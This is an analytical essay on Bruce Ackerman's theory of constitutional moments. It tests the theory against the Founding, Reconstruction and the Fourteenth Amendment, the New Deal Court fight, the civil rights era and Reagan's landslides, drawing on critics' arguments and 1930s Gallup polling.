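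Madison's private explanation to Randolph, which Rakove quotes, is even more awkward for Ackerman. Madison wrote that there were subjects to which "the capacities of the bulk of mankind are unequal," that the Constitution was one of them, and that most people on both sides would have to follow the judgment of leaders they trusted. He was describing public confidence in leaders, which is much less than the informed judgment Ackerman attributes to ordinary citizens. Madison may have underestimated them, but he was one of the best-placed observers.

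### Rakove and Sherry on the precedent

Rakove agrees that the framers bypassed Article XIII but thinks "illegality" is a misleading word for it. He asks who could have prosecuted them, in what court and with what punishment. The convention could only propose, and at every later step the reformers obtained the consent of an existing authority. Ackerman also emphasizes that consent, so on this point they differ mostly over the label.

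Rakove's more important objection is that Ackerman misses an advance in constitutional law. In 1776 and 1777, most states adopted constitutions through wartime assemblies that were also running the government, and none submitted the text to voters. Lawyers followed the maxim that a later law overrides an earlier one of the same rank, so a legislature could presumably repeal a constitution that an earlier legislature had adopted. Thomas Jefferson criticized Virginia's constitution on this ground, and Madison extended the criticism to the Articles of Confederation.

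Massachusetts elected a convention solely to draft its constitution, and the towns then voted on the text. A constitution approved this way could claim to stand above anything a legislature enacted. Rakove concludes that the framers chose state conventions partly out of expediency and partly on this principle, which he calls "super-legality." His argument makes the Founding better evidence of popular will than Ackerman's talk of illegality suggests, because the new procedure consulted voters more directly than the old one. But it makes the Founding a weaker precedent for later departures from the rules, which did not similarly improve how lawmakers consulted the people.

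Madison did not want to repeat the experiment of 1787–88. In *Federalist* 49 and 50, he argued against Jefferson's plan to call conventions whenever two branches of government wanted to correct a breach of the constitution. He thought that frequent appeals to the people would weaken respect for the government, that such experiments were too "ticklish" to multiply, and that party passion would decide the result.

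Sherry reaches a similar conclusion about future amendments. Ackerman relies on Madison's remark in Federalist No. 49 that a "constitutional road to the decision of the people" should stay open for great occasions, and on Hamilton's statement that the Constitution binds the people until they change it by "some solemn and authoritative act." Sherry finds no evidence that either man had anything in mind except Article V, which even lets the states require a new convention, so a later generation could lawfully repeat what was done in Philadelphia. Her reading is the more natural one, but it concerns the framers' plans for later generations, not whether the voters of 1788 approved the Constitution.

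### Congress against the president

Reconstruction began with a dispute over who could speak for the defeated South. Andrew Johnson, a Tennessean who had stayed loyal to the Union, became president after Lincoln's assassination in April 1865. He recognized new governments in the former Confederate states, although only white men could vote for them. Many of these governments adopted Black Codes. According to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters*, these laws generally denied Black Southerners the right to bear arms, to assemble after sunset and to practice certain professions, and often punished unemployment with prison or forced labor.

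When members from these states arrived in Washington in December 1865, both houses of Congress refused to seat them. In *Transformations*, published in Spanish as *We the People II. Transformaciones* (2017), Ackerman treats the refusal as the Republicans' signal that they meant to redefine the Union.

Congress proposed the Fourteenth Amendment in June 1866. The House approved it by 120 votes to 32 and the Senate by 33 to 11. By Ackerman's count, a two-thirds majority would have required 162 votes in the House and 48 in the Senate if every Southern member had been present. The amendment could pass Congress only because the Southern members were missing.

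Johnson sent Congress a formal protest nine days later. He complained that eleven of the thirty-six states had no representatives and that the people had not yet had a chance to express a view. That summer his supporters held a convention in Philadelphia, where delegates from North and South declared that every state had an equal right to a voice and a vote on amendments. Johnson then toured the North by train to campaign against the Republican Congress.

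The Republicans needed 122 House seats in the autumn elections, a majority of the House counting every Southern seat. If they had fallen short, Johnson could have recognized his Northern allies and the excluded Southerners as the lawful Congress. They won 144 seats to the Northern Democrats' 49, along with every Northern legislature and every governorship at stake. Ackerman calls this a triggering election because it gave the Republicans authority to push harder for ratification.

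Henry Raymond, one of Johnson's leading allies, accepted the result. A New York congressman and the editor of *The New York Times*, he had presented the Philadelphia convention's declaration of principles. In early 1867 he told the House that the voters had rejected the president's policy and that he would not imitate a lawyer who keeps arguing after the jury's verdict. He thought the amendment was the settlement the public found most satisfactory. Because Raymond was conceding against his own side, his testimony is some of the best evidence Ackerman has.

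### Ratification as the price of readmission

Johnson encouraged the Southern legislatures to reject the amendment, and by the end of January 1867 nine former Confederate states and Kentucky had done so. Those ten were enough to block it under Article V.

Congress responded with the Reconstruction Act of March 2, 1867, which it passed over Johnson's veto. The act put ten Southern states under military rule. To regain their seats in Congress, they had to do the following:

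- elect a constitutional convention, with Black men voting;
- adopt a new state constitution that gave Black men the vote, and have Congress approve it;
- ratify the Fourteenth Amendment through the new legislature;
- wait until enough other states had ratified to make the amendment law.

Tennessee was exempt because it had ratified in July 1866 and Congress had readmitted it at once. A second act, three weeks later, ordered the army to register voters and run the elections. Senator William Pitt Fessenden of Maine, an influential Republican, wanted to leave the first move to the states. He warned that Southerners could otherwise say Congress had compelled them to return. The Senate rejected his amendment 33 to 14.

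Johnson commanded the army that was supposed to carry out this program, and he obstructed the program until the House impeached him in February 1868. The main charge was that he had unlawfully dismissed his secretary of war, but one article also accused him of denying that the sitting Congress was lawful and had the power to propose amendments. During his Senate trial, Johnson privately assured moderate Republicans that he would stop interfering, and he nominated General John Schofield, whom they trusted, to run the War Department. In May the Senate fell one vote short of removing him.

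Johnson's retreat completes Ackerman's pattern, but it was only partial. He kept vetoing the bills that readmitted Southern states, and Congress kept overriding him. He also gave way to save his office, so his change of conduct is weak evidence that he had come to accept the voters' judgment. In July 1868 the secretary of state proclaimed the Fourteenth Amendment part of the Constitution, and in November Ulysses Grant won the presidency for the Republicans.

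### Did the voters of 1866 approve the amendment?

Sandalow accepts that the formal process of Article V cannot explain the Fourteenth Amendment, but he denies that the 1866 election can do so instead. The South elected no one to the Congress that claimed the mandate. He calls it a fiction to hear the people's voice in such an election, and a dangerous one, because those who speak for "the People" tend to count only those who agree with them. He finds this tendency in Ackerman's 1984 lectures, where Ackerman wrote that, as the Republicans saw it, admitting the Southern members would only "stifle the voice of the People."

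Sandalow also doubts that Northern voters were judging the amendment. Johnson never mentioned it on his speaking tour. He behaved so badly, and defended the loyalty of white Southerners so insistently, that by one contemporary estimate he cost his side a million Northern votes. Ackerman had written in an earlier article that Johnson toured the country asking voters to repudiate the amendment. Sandalow checked Ackerman's sources and found that the main one, historian Eric Foner, reported the opposite.

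Lawyers now care mostly about the amendment's first section, on citizenship and equal protection. But its second section cut a state's representation in the House if the state denied Black men the vote, and its third barred many former Confederate officials from office. Northerners who had just fought a war had strong reasons to want the second and third sections, whatever they thought about equal rights. A vote for a Republican could therefore express support for equality, fear of returning Confederate leaders or disgust with Johnson.

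Ackerman answers part of this in *Transformations*. Johnson's silence on the tour matters less than Sandalow suggests, because he had already protested the amendment in a public message and the Republicans had built their campaign around it. Voters who followed politics could tell which side opposed it. Ackerman also uses "the People" to mean a long exchange between political leaders and citizens, in which each vote shapes the next round of argument, so he rejects the idea that the people "spoke" in a single election. On this view, the 1866 election shifted the balance between Congress and the president, and Johnson's side had another chance to win in 1868.

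This is a good reply to the charge that Ackerman treats an election as a referendum, but it does not separate the issues that the Republicans had combined. Northern voters in 1866 clearly rejected Johnson's terms for readmitting the South, and most accepted the amendment as part of the alternative. It is much less clear that they had reached a considered judgment about equal rights, and their later conduct suggests that many had not. Sandalow points out that the amendment had almost ceased to protect Black Southerners within little more than a decade, and that it did little for them for well over half a century. A settled judgment should have lasted longer. Ackerman can reply that later politicians and judges betrayed the decision, but if the commitment had been deep, more voters would have objected.

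### Exclusion and coercion

Ackerman insists that the white South took part in the process. The president was a white Southerner who used all the powers of his office to argue its case. The 122-seat threshold counted Southern districts equally with Northern ones. It even favored white Southerners, because the House still allotted seats by a formula that counted three-fifths of the formerly enslaved population, none of whom could vote in the South. Ackerman calculates that the average Northern district had 60 percent more potential voters than the average Southern one.

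This shows that the Republicans had to beat a strong opponent, but having an eloquent ally in office does not mean that Southerners took part as voters. The threshold is more useful as a worst-case test, since it treats every missing Southern seat as a vote against the Republicans, who still passed with 22 seats to spare. The test has limits, because a party's share of seats can be much larger than its share of the vote, and the 144 Republicans were still short of two-thirds of a full House. The Founding would fail any such test, because the people who had no vote far outnumbered those who did.

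The constitutional scholar Akhil Amar defends the exclusion of the South in *America's Constitution* (2005). He argues that Congress could lawfully refuse the Southern members because the Constitution makes each house the judge of its own elections, and the Southern elections had shut out nearly all Black men, a quarter or more of the free adult men in each state. He imagines a contest in which candidate A leads by ten thousand votes, but someone has destroyed thirty thousand ballots. Congress may refuse to seat A if A's allies destroyed ballots from B's hometown, but B has no grounds for complaint if B's own allies destroyed ballots in A's stronghold. By this reasoning, the white governments of 1865 could not claim to be the authentic voice of their states.

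Coercion raises a different problem, because a yes vote cast under threat is little evidence of what the voter believes. The safest course is to set such votes aside and count the others. The amendment needed 28 of the 37 states. By July 1868, 23 states that were not subject to the Reconstruction Acts had ratified it, including Ohio and New Jersey, which had since tried to withdraw. The other five, Arkansas, Florida, North Carolina, Louisiana and South Carolina, ratified while Congress was withholding their seats. Without that pressure, the amendment would have failed under the ordinary count.

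Some Republicans avoided the need for coerced votes by leaving the former Confederate states out of the total. Amar calculates that nineteen of the twenty-five loyal states, the fewest that would make up three-quarters, had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment by mid-February 1867, before the Reconstruction Act passed. *The History of the Loyal Denominator*, an article in the Louisiana Law Review, collects evidence that this way of counting had wide support, though Congress never officially adopted it. Because it leaves out the rest of the country, it supports a claim only about what the people of the loyal states wanted.

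The five Southern votes still count as some evidence of popular will. The legislatures that cast them answered to a new electorate in which Black men could vote, and many of those men surely wanted the amendment. The threat worked mainly against white Southerners who opposed the amendment. Some of them might have agreed without the threat, and nobody can now say how many. The new electorate was far more representative than the old one, but Congress, which needed the amendment ratified, had decided who could register and had barred some former Confederate leaders.

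The Founding also involved pressure to ratify. In May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island, and the state ratified before the House acted. Twelve states had already joined, so the new government did not depend on Rhode Island's consent, whereas supporters of the Fourteenth Amendment needed ratification from the states they were pressing. The formal ratifications of 1868 are therefore poor evidence of what the whole people wanted, and Ackerman's case rests mostly on the elections.

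## Did the election of 1936 approve a new constitutional order?

The New Deal is the hardest case for Ackerman because its supporters never wrote their changes into the Constitution. Americans ratified two amendments in 1933, but one changed when presidents and members of Congress take office, and the other ended Prohibition. The states ratified repeal within ten months of Congress proposing it, so Article V could work quickly when enough people agreed. Yet an amendment that would have let Congress ban child labor had been pending since 1924. If Americans approved a new constitutional order in the 1930s, they did so mainly by voting for Franklin Roosevelt and his party.

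### From the first New Deal to the new justices

Roosevelt won the presidency in November 1932 with 57 percent of the popular vote, three years into the Depression. In 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which industries wrote codes fixing wages, hours and trade practices. It also passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which paid farmers to plant less and raised the money by taxing food processors. In 1935 it passed the Wagner Act, which protected workers' right to form unions and bargain collectively, and the Social Security Act, which created old-age pensions and supported unemployment insurance.

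The Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act unanimously on May 27, 1935, in *Schechter Poultry*. On January 6, 1936, in *United States v. Butler*, six justices rejected the tax that paid for the farm program. In May the Court threw out a law regulating the coal industry, and on June 1, in *Morehead v. Tipaldo*, it voted 5 to 4 against New York's minimum wage for women.

On November 3, 1936, Roosevelt won 60.7 percent of the popular vote. Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas, won 36.5 percent and carried only Maine and Vermont. On February 5, 1937, Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint up to six more justices, one for each sitting justice who stayed on past seventy, a plan his opponents called Court-packing.

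The Court changed course before Congress voted on Roosevelt's plan. On March 29, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women by 5 to 4. It upheld the Wagner Act by the same margin on April 12, and the Social Security Act in May. The Senate shelved the plan in July. Justice Willis Van Devanter, a steady opponent of the New Deal, retired that summer, and by the end of 1941 Roosevelt had appointed seven of the nine justices.

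Ackerman fits these events into the five phases of his later scheme:

| Phase | Events |
|---|---|
| Signaling | The election of 1932 |
| Proposing | The statutes of 1933 and, after the Court began rejecting them, the statutes of 1935 |
| Triggering | The election of 1936 |
| Ratifying | The Court plan, which he calls an "unconventional threat," and the Court's "switch in time" |
| Consolidating | The elections of 1938 and 1940, the new justices and their opinions |

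In the earlier, four-stage version, the years from 1935 to 1937 are the period of mobilized deliberation. The political scientist Walter Dean Burnham, in *Constitutional Moments and Punctuated Equilibria*, thinks the New Deal fits this model better than Reconstruction does, because the reformers won several elections in a row before the resisting institution gave way.

Ackerman also gives the old Court an honorable role. The historian Laura Kalman, in *Law, Politics, and the New Deal(s)*, quotes his description of its early rulings as "a principled challenge to a rising movement of revolutionary reform." Kalman thinks he exaggerates how much the Court's resistance contributed to the better statutes of 1935. Ackerman's theory holds only if voters in 1936 understood that they were being asked about the constitution.

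### What the campaign was about

William Leuchtenburg's *When the People Spoke, What Did They Say?* checks this claim against newspapers, polls and letters from hundreds of manuscript collections. He found that Roosevelt had spoken out against the Court and regretted it. A few days after *Schechter*, Roosevelt complained to reporters of a "horse-and-buggy definition of interstate commerce" and suggested the country might need five or ten years to settle the question. The press reacted so badly that he said almost nothing more about the Court for a year. After *Tipaldo*, he said the justices were marking out a "no-man's-land" where neither the states nor the federal government could act, but he would not say what he meant to do about it.

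Leuchtenburg gives three reasons for Roosevelt's silence about the Court. Roosevelt did not want Republicans to rally around the Constitution, he expected the Court to make itself more unpopular, and he had not yet chosen a remedy. The Democratic platform was deliberately vague for similar reasons. Attorney General Homer Cummings wanted wording that would suggest an amendment might not be necessary, so the party promised a "clarifying amendment" only if ordinary legislation failed. Roosevelt did not mention the Court once during the campaign.

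Roosevelt's opponents mentioned the Supreme Court constantly during the 1936 campaign. The Republicans pledged in their platform to resist all attempts to impair the Court's authority. The newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst told his readers that Roosevelt would pack the Court, and former president Herbert Hoover demanded to know whether he meant to "stuff" it. At Madison Square Garden, just before the election, the Republican nominee, Alf Landon, asked whether Roosevelt would submit an amendment to the people or get around the Constitution by tampering with the Court, and said that "no one can be sure."

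The Court's critics were just as vocal. After *Butler*, someone in Ames, Iowa, hanged life-size effigies of the six justices in the majority beside a highway. Members of Congress introduced more than a hundred measures against the Court in 1936. *Tipaldo* embarrassed even conservatives. Leuchtenburg found only ten editorials that favored the decision in a sample of 344 from newspapers. The Republicans had planned to defend the Court without reservation, but they promised to support state minimum wages for women and children.

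After the election, Interior Secretary Harold Ickes argued that voters had given Roosevelt a mandate to pack the Court. He compared them to a jury that had heard the Republicans say re-electing Roosevelt meant packing the Court, had heard no argument from the Democrats, and had returned an overwhelming verdict. The argument is clever but unconvincing, because Roosevelt's supporters were telling voters that the charge was false. A letter printed prominently in *The New York Times* in the last weeks of the campaign said there was no evidence that he wanted to enlarge the Court. Anyone who believed this could vote for Roosevelt and still oppose any change to the Court.

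Leuchtenburg concludes that Ackerman "goes much too far" in suggesting that voters were consciously amending the Constitution. He found no letter expressing that intention. But he accepts Ackerman's claim that the people were supporting "a change in their governing philosophy." Roosevelt campaigned openly for an active national government, and Landon attacked it, even saying that Social Security would require workers to wear identification tags around their necks. Voters could see that difference clearly, and Leuchtenburg thinks Ackerman's critics should concede that they could.

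The proposal stage in Ackerman's theory requires something definite enough to argue over, but Roosevelt offered no constitutional text and kept his intentions about the Court to himself. Ackerman can reply that the New Deal statutes were the proposal. That reply works fairly well for Social Security, which both candidates discussed, but the legal scholar Larry Kramer objects that nobody asked voters to adopt the broad principles that came to define the new order.

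### What the polls found

The legal historian Barry Cushman looked for more direct evidence in opinion polls in *Mr. Dooley and Mr. Gallup* (2002). George Gallup and Elmo Roper began publishing national polls in 1935, and Cushman collected their questions on public issues through 1940. The figures below are Gallup's and exclude people who gave no opinion.

| Question | Date | In favor |
|---|---|---|
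| Compulsory old-age insurance, paid for equally by workers and employers | Nov. 1936 | 68% |
| Reviving the Agricultural Adjustment Act | Feb. 1937 | 41% |
| Enacting a second Recovery Act | Feb. 1937 | 53% |
| Amendment to regulate minimum wages | June 1936 | 70% |
| Amendment letting Congress limit or ban work by people under 18 | Feb. 1937 | 76% |
| Amendment giving Congress power over agriculture, commerce, industry and labor | Dec. 1936 | 45% |
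| Amendment giving Congress "greater power" over industry and agriculture | Mar. 1937 | 58% |
| The Court should be more liberal in reviewing New Deal measures | Nov. 1936 | 59% |
| Limiting the Court's power to declare acts of Congress unconstitutional | Nov. 1936 | 41% |
| Roosevelt's plan for the Court | Feb. 1937 | 47% |
| Amendment making justices retire between 70 and 75 | Apr. 1937 | 64% |

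People wanted pensions, minimum wages and an end to child labor, and wanted the justices to stop blocking such measures. But six weeks after the landslide, most of those with an opinion opposed giving Congress general power over the economy. The "greater power" wording drew more support in March 1937, perhaps because, as Cushman suggests, people saw an amendment as an alternative to packing the Court. By August only 48 percent favored the trend toward centralizing power in Washington.

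None of Gallup's published polls found a majority for the Court plan. Support stayed between 46 and 49 percent from February to May 1937, and 62 percent rejected a compromise that would have added two justices. Yet the popularity of compulsory retirement suggests that many people would have accepted a younger Court if Roosevelt had sought it by formal amendment. If so, the public preferred an option he had not offered. Ackerman's pairwise test is meant to detect such a preference.

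### How far to trust the numbers

Polling in the 1930s was crude. Gallup and Roper used quota samples, in which an interviewer had to interview a set number of men, farmers or people on relief, but could choose which ones to approach. Interviewers tended to pick the more articulate people in each category. Many interviewers were middle-class, and some workers who feared for their jobs probably gave a stranger the answer their boss would have liked. On political questions Gallup tried to represent people who voted, so his samples left out most Black Southerners, whom Southern states kept from voting.

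Polling errors could be large. In 1936 Gallup underestimated Roosevelt's vote by 6.9 percentage points, partly because he had too few poor people in his sample. Roper, polling for *Fortune* magazine, came within one point of Roosevelt's share, and Gallup's later forecasts improved. But if Gallup's samples were still short of Roosevelt voters in early 1937, he probably understated support for the Court plan. A correction of two or three points would turn 48 percent into a bare majority, but no plausible correction would match Roosevelt's share of the vote in November.

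Gallup regularly left people without an opinion out of his percentages, which hides how many of them there were. In April 1938 he asked whether Congress should revise the Wagner Act, repeal it or leave it alone. Among those who gave an opinion, 43 percent wanted to revise it, 19 percent to repeal it and 38 percent to leave it unchanged. But 56 percent of all respondents either did not know the act or had no opinion. The Wagner Act was one of the New Deal's two or three most important laws, and the Court had upheld it a year earlier after a national quarrel. Ackerman expects mobilized deliberation to replace ignorance with information, but here it had not done so for more than half the public.

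### How much did the law have to change?

Cushman also uses the polls to argue that the Court could have satisfied the public with only modest changes in doctrine. Two precedents blocked popular measures, one by barring minimum wages for women and the other by barring federal laws against child labor. The Court overruled the first in *Parrish* and the second in *United States v. Darby* (1941). Cushman thinks most of the other measures the public wanted were already lawful.

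His best example is federal spending. In *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923) the Court ruled that an individual taxpayer could not sue to stop Congress from spending general revenue. The farm program failed in *Butler* because Congress had tied its payments to a particular tax, which the food processors could challenge. In 1936 Congress passed a new law that paid farmers from general funds, and nobody had standing to sue. The same rule protected most of the New Deal's relief programs. When Gallup asked in 1939 what Roosevelt's greatest accomplishment had been, the most common answer was relief and public jobs, neither of which required a new constitutional doctrine.

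This is good evidence that the public did not demand a revolution in constitutional law. There may still have been one, because the Court went further than the public asked. The decisions that most clearly broke with the old order had some of the weakest popular support. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court let Congress limit the wheat that a farmer grew partly to feed his own animals. In a *Fortune* survey of June 1939, 73 percent of those with an opinion had opposed federal efforts to raise farm prices by controlling production.

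### Why Justice Roberts's vote matters

Four justices in 1936 were firm conservatives and three were liberals, with Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Justice Owen Roberts between them. Roberts voted against the minimum wage in *Tipaldo* and for it ten months later in *Parrish*, and his vote decided both cases.

Externalist historians, such as Leuchtenburg and Kalman, attribute the change to political pressure. Internalists, such as Cushman, attribute it to legal developments that had begun earlier. They can point to *Nebbia v. New York*, a 1934 decision in which Roberts upheld state control of milk prices and said that states were free to adopt reasonable economic policies. Roberts later explained that New York's lawyers in *Tipaldo* had not asked the Court to overrule its old minimum-wage precedent, and that the question was properly before him only in *Parrish*. But his explanation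 is hard to accept completely, because he had joined a sweeping majority opinion in *Tipaldo* without writing separately to limit it.

The dates rule out the simplest externalist account, that Roberts changed his position in response to Roosevelt's Court-packing plan. The justices voted on *Parrish* in private on December 19, 1936, more than six weeks after the election and seven weeks before Roosevelt announced the plan. Roberts had taken his new position by that vote. Justice Harlan Stone was ill and the others divided 4 to 4, so the Court waited for Stone to return before deciding.

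The timing matters because the Court's retreat is evidence of something different under each explanation. If Roberts was following his own view of the law, the voters did not cause him to yield, and the Court did not give way as Ackerman's ratifying phase requires. If he was responding to the election, Ackerman has his best case, because the Court had resisted and then accepted the voters' judgment before anyone threatened it. But if Roberts was trying to save the Court from Roosevelt's plan, he was yielding to a measure that most of the public opposed, and his retreat is poor evidence of what the people wanted.

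The December 19 vote fits the first two explanations, but it doesn't settle the matter for the Wagner Act cases, which the Court heard in February, just after Roosevelt announced his plan. In those cases Roberts accepted a much broader view of interstate commerce than he had in the coal decision of 1936.

Kalman had earlier doubted that the election could have moved the justices, because the Court had struck down Roosevelt's laws even after voters showed their support for him in the congressional elections of 1934. She now thinks Ackerman may be right, partly because Van Devanter's papers show that he thought a Republican victory possible. If Roberts thought so too, he would have learned something new from the size of the landslide. Roberts later hinted at both kinds of political explanation. In lectures in 1951 he suggested that the Court had taken notice of the popular will, and in 1954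 he told senators that he had been fully conscious of the "tremendous strain and threat" to the Court.

Ackerman says he cares about the public meaning of the decisions, not which account is right. In his view, Roosevelt, Congress and ordinary citizens all took them as a sign that the Court had accepted the New Deal. Cushman replies that the public hardly seems to have noticed. Support for the plan barely changed after *Parrish* and fell by less than five points after the Wagner Act decisions. Some of the government's own lawyers did not think those decisions had changed much.

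Gallup's unpublished polls support Ackerman more than Cushman allows. In late March 1937, 46 percent of all respondents supported the court-packing plan, 45 percent opposed it and 9 percent had no opinion. Two months later, after the Court had upheld the Wagner Act and Van Devanter had announced his retirement, support had fallen to 33 percent. Opposition had not grown, but the share with no opinion had risen to 24 percent, as one would expect if people thought the dispute was no longer urgent. This supports Ackerman only weakly, because the polls cannot separate the effect of the decisions from that of the retirement.

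### Can a landslide deliver a constitutional verdict?

Cushman cites James Bryce, a British observer of American politics, who wrote that choosing people for office is an indirect and often unsatisfactory way of stating views on policy. A voter casts a single vote on all of a candidate's positions, record and personality at once. The political scientist V. O. Key concluded that winning an election does not show that a majority shares the winner's opinions.

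Research on individual voters strengthens the warning. Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied interviews from the 1956 election and reported in 1964 that only about one voter in six used anything like a general political outlook to judge the parties. About four in ten either credited a party with good or bad times or mentioned no issue at all. Ackerman can answer that 1956 was a year of normal politics, but this helps him only if voters in 1936 were different, and the evidence on that is mixed. Turnout rose sharply in 1936, and poorer voters moved heavily toward Roosevelt. But when Gallup asked people around the end of 1936 to name the most vital issue facing the country, neither the Court nor the Constitution was among the nine most common answers.

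Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels offer a more damaging explanation in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They found that Roosevelt did best in 1936 where incomes had grown most that year, and concluded that he would probably have lost if the recession of 1937–38 had come two years earlier. They also found that Depression-era voters in other countries threw out governments of both the left and the right, then kept whichever party was in office when the economy recovered. On this account, much of the 1936 landslide was due to the timing of the recovery.

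Key's own work points the other way. He used Gallup's data to study people who changed parties between elections, found that they usually moved toward the party whose policies they preferred, and wrote that voters "are not fools." The two findings are compatible if most voters knew roughly what they thought of Roosevelt's programs while a smaller number, moved by the economy, determined the size of his majority. That would support a verdict on pensions or relief, but hardly one on the reach of the commerce power. Even Ackerman doesn't think a large victory is enough, since he denies that Ronald Reagan's landslides produced a constitutional moment.

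### Ackerman's reply

Ackerman argues that Americans supported the New Deal's principles through "three Presidential, and six Congressional, elections," not only in 1936. A run of victories is harder to attribute to an economic boom or a weak opponent than a single victory is, because the losing party has time to learn from its defeats and change its approach.

Some of Ackerman's best evidence comes from the years after 1936. In 1938, during a recession and after the failure of the Court plan, Republicans nearly doubled their seats in the House. Kalman thinks the Court fight helped to stop further reform for a quarter of a century. But Roosevelt, though weakened, kept what he had already won. Congress had passed a federal minimum-wage law that June, and in December Gallup found that 71 percent of those with an opinion approved of it, including 51 percent of Republicans. In a *Fortune* survey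 of March 1939, only 27 percent wanted to let conservatives try to undo the damage of the New Deal, while 41 percent wanted to improve the existing laws and try nothing new.

In 1940 the Republicans nominated Wendell Willkie, who accepted Social Security, collective bargaining and minimum wages. He lost to Roosevelt by 55 percent to 45, but war in Europe dominated the election, so the result is weak evidence of public support for the welfare state. Willkie's platform is better evidence, because a party that had called the New Deal a betrayal of American traditions in 1936 no longer thought it could win by promising to abolish it.

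A run of elections helps to rule out a passing mood, and the public seems to have reached a lasting judgment in favor of pensions, minimum wages and federal responsibility for the poor. But these elections did not show whether Americans wanted Congress to have nearly unlimited power over the economy, because voters were never asked that question. When Gallup asked something close to it in December 1936, most of those with an opinion said no.

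## Can anyone recognize a constitutional moment while it is happening?

Historians have needed unpublished polls, private letters and the papers of dead justices to argue about what voters decided in 1936. The justices had none of this when they voted on the minimum wage that December. Yet under Ackerman's theory, their duty depended on what the voters had decided. Judges must defend the old constitution against ordinary politicians until the people change it, and then defend the new one. Judges who give way too early let politicians take a power that belongs to the people, and those who give way too late obstruct the people.

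Sherry argues that Ackerman describes what has to happen but never explains "how we are to know when it has happened." His examples of the Founding and Reconstruction don't help, because both produced a written text that any judge could recognize without a theory. That leaves the New Deal, the one movement he says succeeded by the informal route, and the Reagan years, his main example of failure. The only major difference he identifies between them is that Roosevelt got the justices he wanted and Reagan did not. Sherry calls this "winner's history," because we learn whether a movement spoke for the people by waiting to see whether its changes survive. Until then, nobody can say whether judges who carry out its program are obeying the people or usurping their rights.

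Ackerman could answer that a constitutional moment, like a trial, has no verdict until the end. His stages take years, and an observer can tell at any point how far a movement has got. But a neutral judge declares a trial over, while Ackerman's process ends when the Supreme Court and the defeated politicians, who are parties to the dispute, stop resisting. Ackerman recognized part of this danger when he warned, in a passage that Sherry quotes, that some future Court might make its own "switch in time" without the broad support that existed in the 1930s. Citizens watching that Court would see much the same thing as citizens saw in 1937.

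### The civil rights era

Apart from the New Deal, the civil rights era is Ackerman's best example of change without a formal amendment. *Judicial Popular Constitutionalism* (Donnelly, 2015) sets out Ackerman's sequence, which begins with the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Brown*. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination in workplaces, hotels, restaurants and theaters. That November, President Lyndon Johnson beat Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the act. Congress then passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968. The Court rejected legal challenges to the new laws, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, enforced them.

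*A Third Founding* (Balkinization, 2014) contains Ackerman's defense of this history against skeptics, in which he turns the charge of winner's history against them. He argues that modern lawyers find it hard to believe *Brown* was ever in doubt because the movement won so completely, and that one has to read the losers to see what was at stake. In 1956 Southern members of Congress denounced *Brown* as an exercise of "naked power" and contrary to the Constitution. In 1959 Herbert Wechsler, a leading law professor with no sympathy for segregation, told a Harvard audience that the decision lacked a neutral principle. Just before the 1964 act, only 2 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. Reading the losers is a good method for an observer without hindsight, since the losing side has every reason to announce that the constitution is in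 danger, but it is easy to abuse because losing politicians say this in most years.

The public was paying attention. About 70 million people watched Johnson propose the voting rights bill after police attacked marchers in Selma, Alabama, and in Gallup polls that spring, roughly half of respondents named civil rights as the country's most important problem. These figures weaken the legal scholar John McGinnis's suspicion, raised on Balkinization, that voters in the 1960s cared mostly about their own finances, as they usually do.

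It is harder to say what they had decided. In October 1964, 58 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the new Civil Rights Act. In November, Californians gave Johnson 59 percent of their votes, and on the same ballot 65 percent voted to cancel their state's law against racial discrimination in housing. Many of them must have supported the president who signed the Civil Rights Act while rejecting the same principle in housing. Four years later Congress banned housing discrimination nationally, and Ackerman counts that statute as part of what the people decided. But the most direct evidence from the year of his triggering election suggests the opposite, at least in the country's most populous state.

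The later elections are just as ambiguous without hindsight. Democrats lost 47 House seats in 1966. In 1968 Nixon won with 43 percent, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey took slightly less, and George Wallace, who as governor of Alabama had tried to keep Black students out of its university, took more than 13 percent. Ackerman treats this election as confirmation because Nixon left the openly racist vote to Wallace and then broke Southern resistance to school desegregation by the fall of 1970. That argument depends on what Nixon did in 1970, and in November 1968 an observer could have correctly said that 57 percent of voters had just rejected the party of the Civil Rights Act.

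Ackerman also thinks the people adopted the principle that government must not allow institutions to humiliate a group of citizens, which he finds in *Brown*. *Ackerman's Brown*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, replies that Chief Justice Earl Warren deliberately left out any such account. Warren wanted an opinion that was short, unemotional and "above all, non-accusatory," and he never mentioned the officials who imposed segregation. Ackerman can point to Warren's remark that segregation gives Black children a feeling of inferiority. But if scholars sixty years later still disagree about whether the principle is in the opinion, few voters in 1964 could have known they were adopting it.

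McGinnis adds that the 1960s lack the pattern of resistance and surrender. In the 1930s the Court blocked a popular program and then gave way, whereas in the 1960s it was ahead of the public. It upheld the 1964 act unanimously within six months, relying on the broad commerce power it had accepted after 1937. Opposition came from Southern governors and from senators who filibustered for weeks. Ackerman is entitled to count this resistance, but its collapse is weaker evidence than the Court's surrender in 1937, because in 1964 and 1965 their colleagues outvoted Southern politicians without changing their minds.

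### Why Reagan's landslide did not count

A large victory is the easiest evidence to see at the time, but it does not distinguish the cases Ackerman accepts from the ones he rejects.

| Election | Winner | Share of the popular vote | House seats for the winner's party (of 435) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Roosevelt | 60.8% | 334 |
| 1964 | Johnson | 61.1% | 295 |
| 1972 | Nixon | 60.7% | 192 |
| 1984 | Reagan | 58.8% | 182 |
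| 2024 | Trump | 49.8% | 220 |

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 declaring that government was the problem, and in 1984 he carried forty-nine states. By Ackerman's account, he then tried to undo the New Deal with the same method that had secured it, Supreme Court appointments. The Senate confirmed Antonin Scalia in 1986. In 1987 Reagan nominated Robert Bork, an appeals court judge and severe critic of the Warren Court, who explained his views at length in televised hearings. The Senate rejected him by 58 votes to 42, and the seat went to Anthony Kennedy. Ackerman concludes that Reagan's movement made its case to the country but failed to persuade it.

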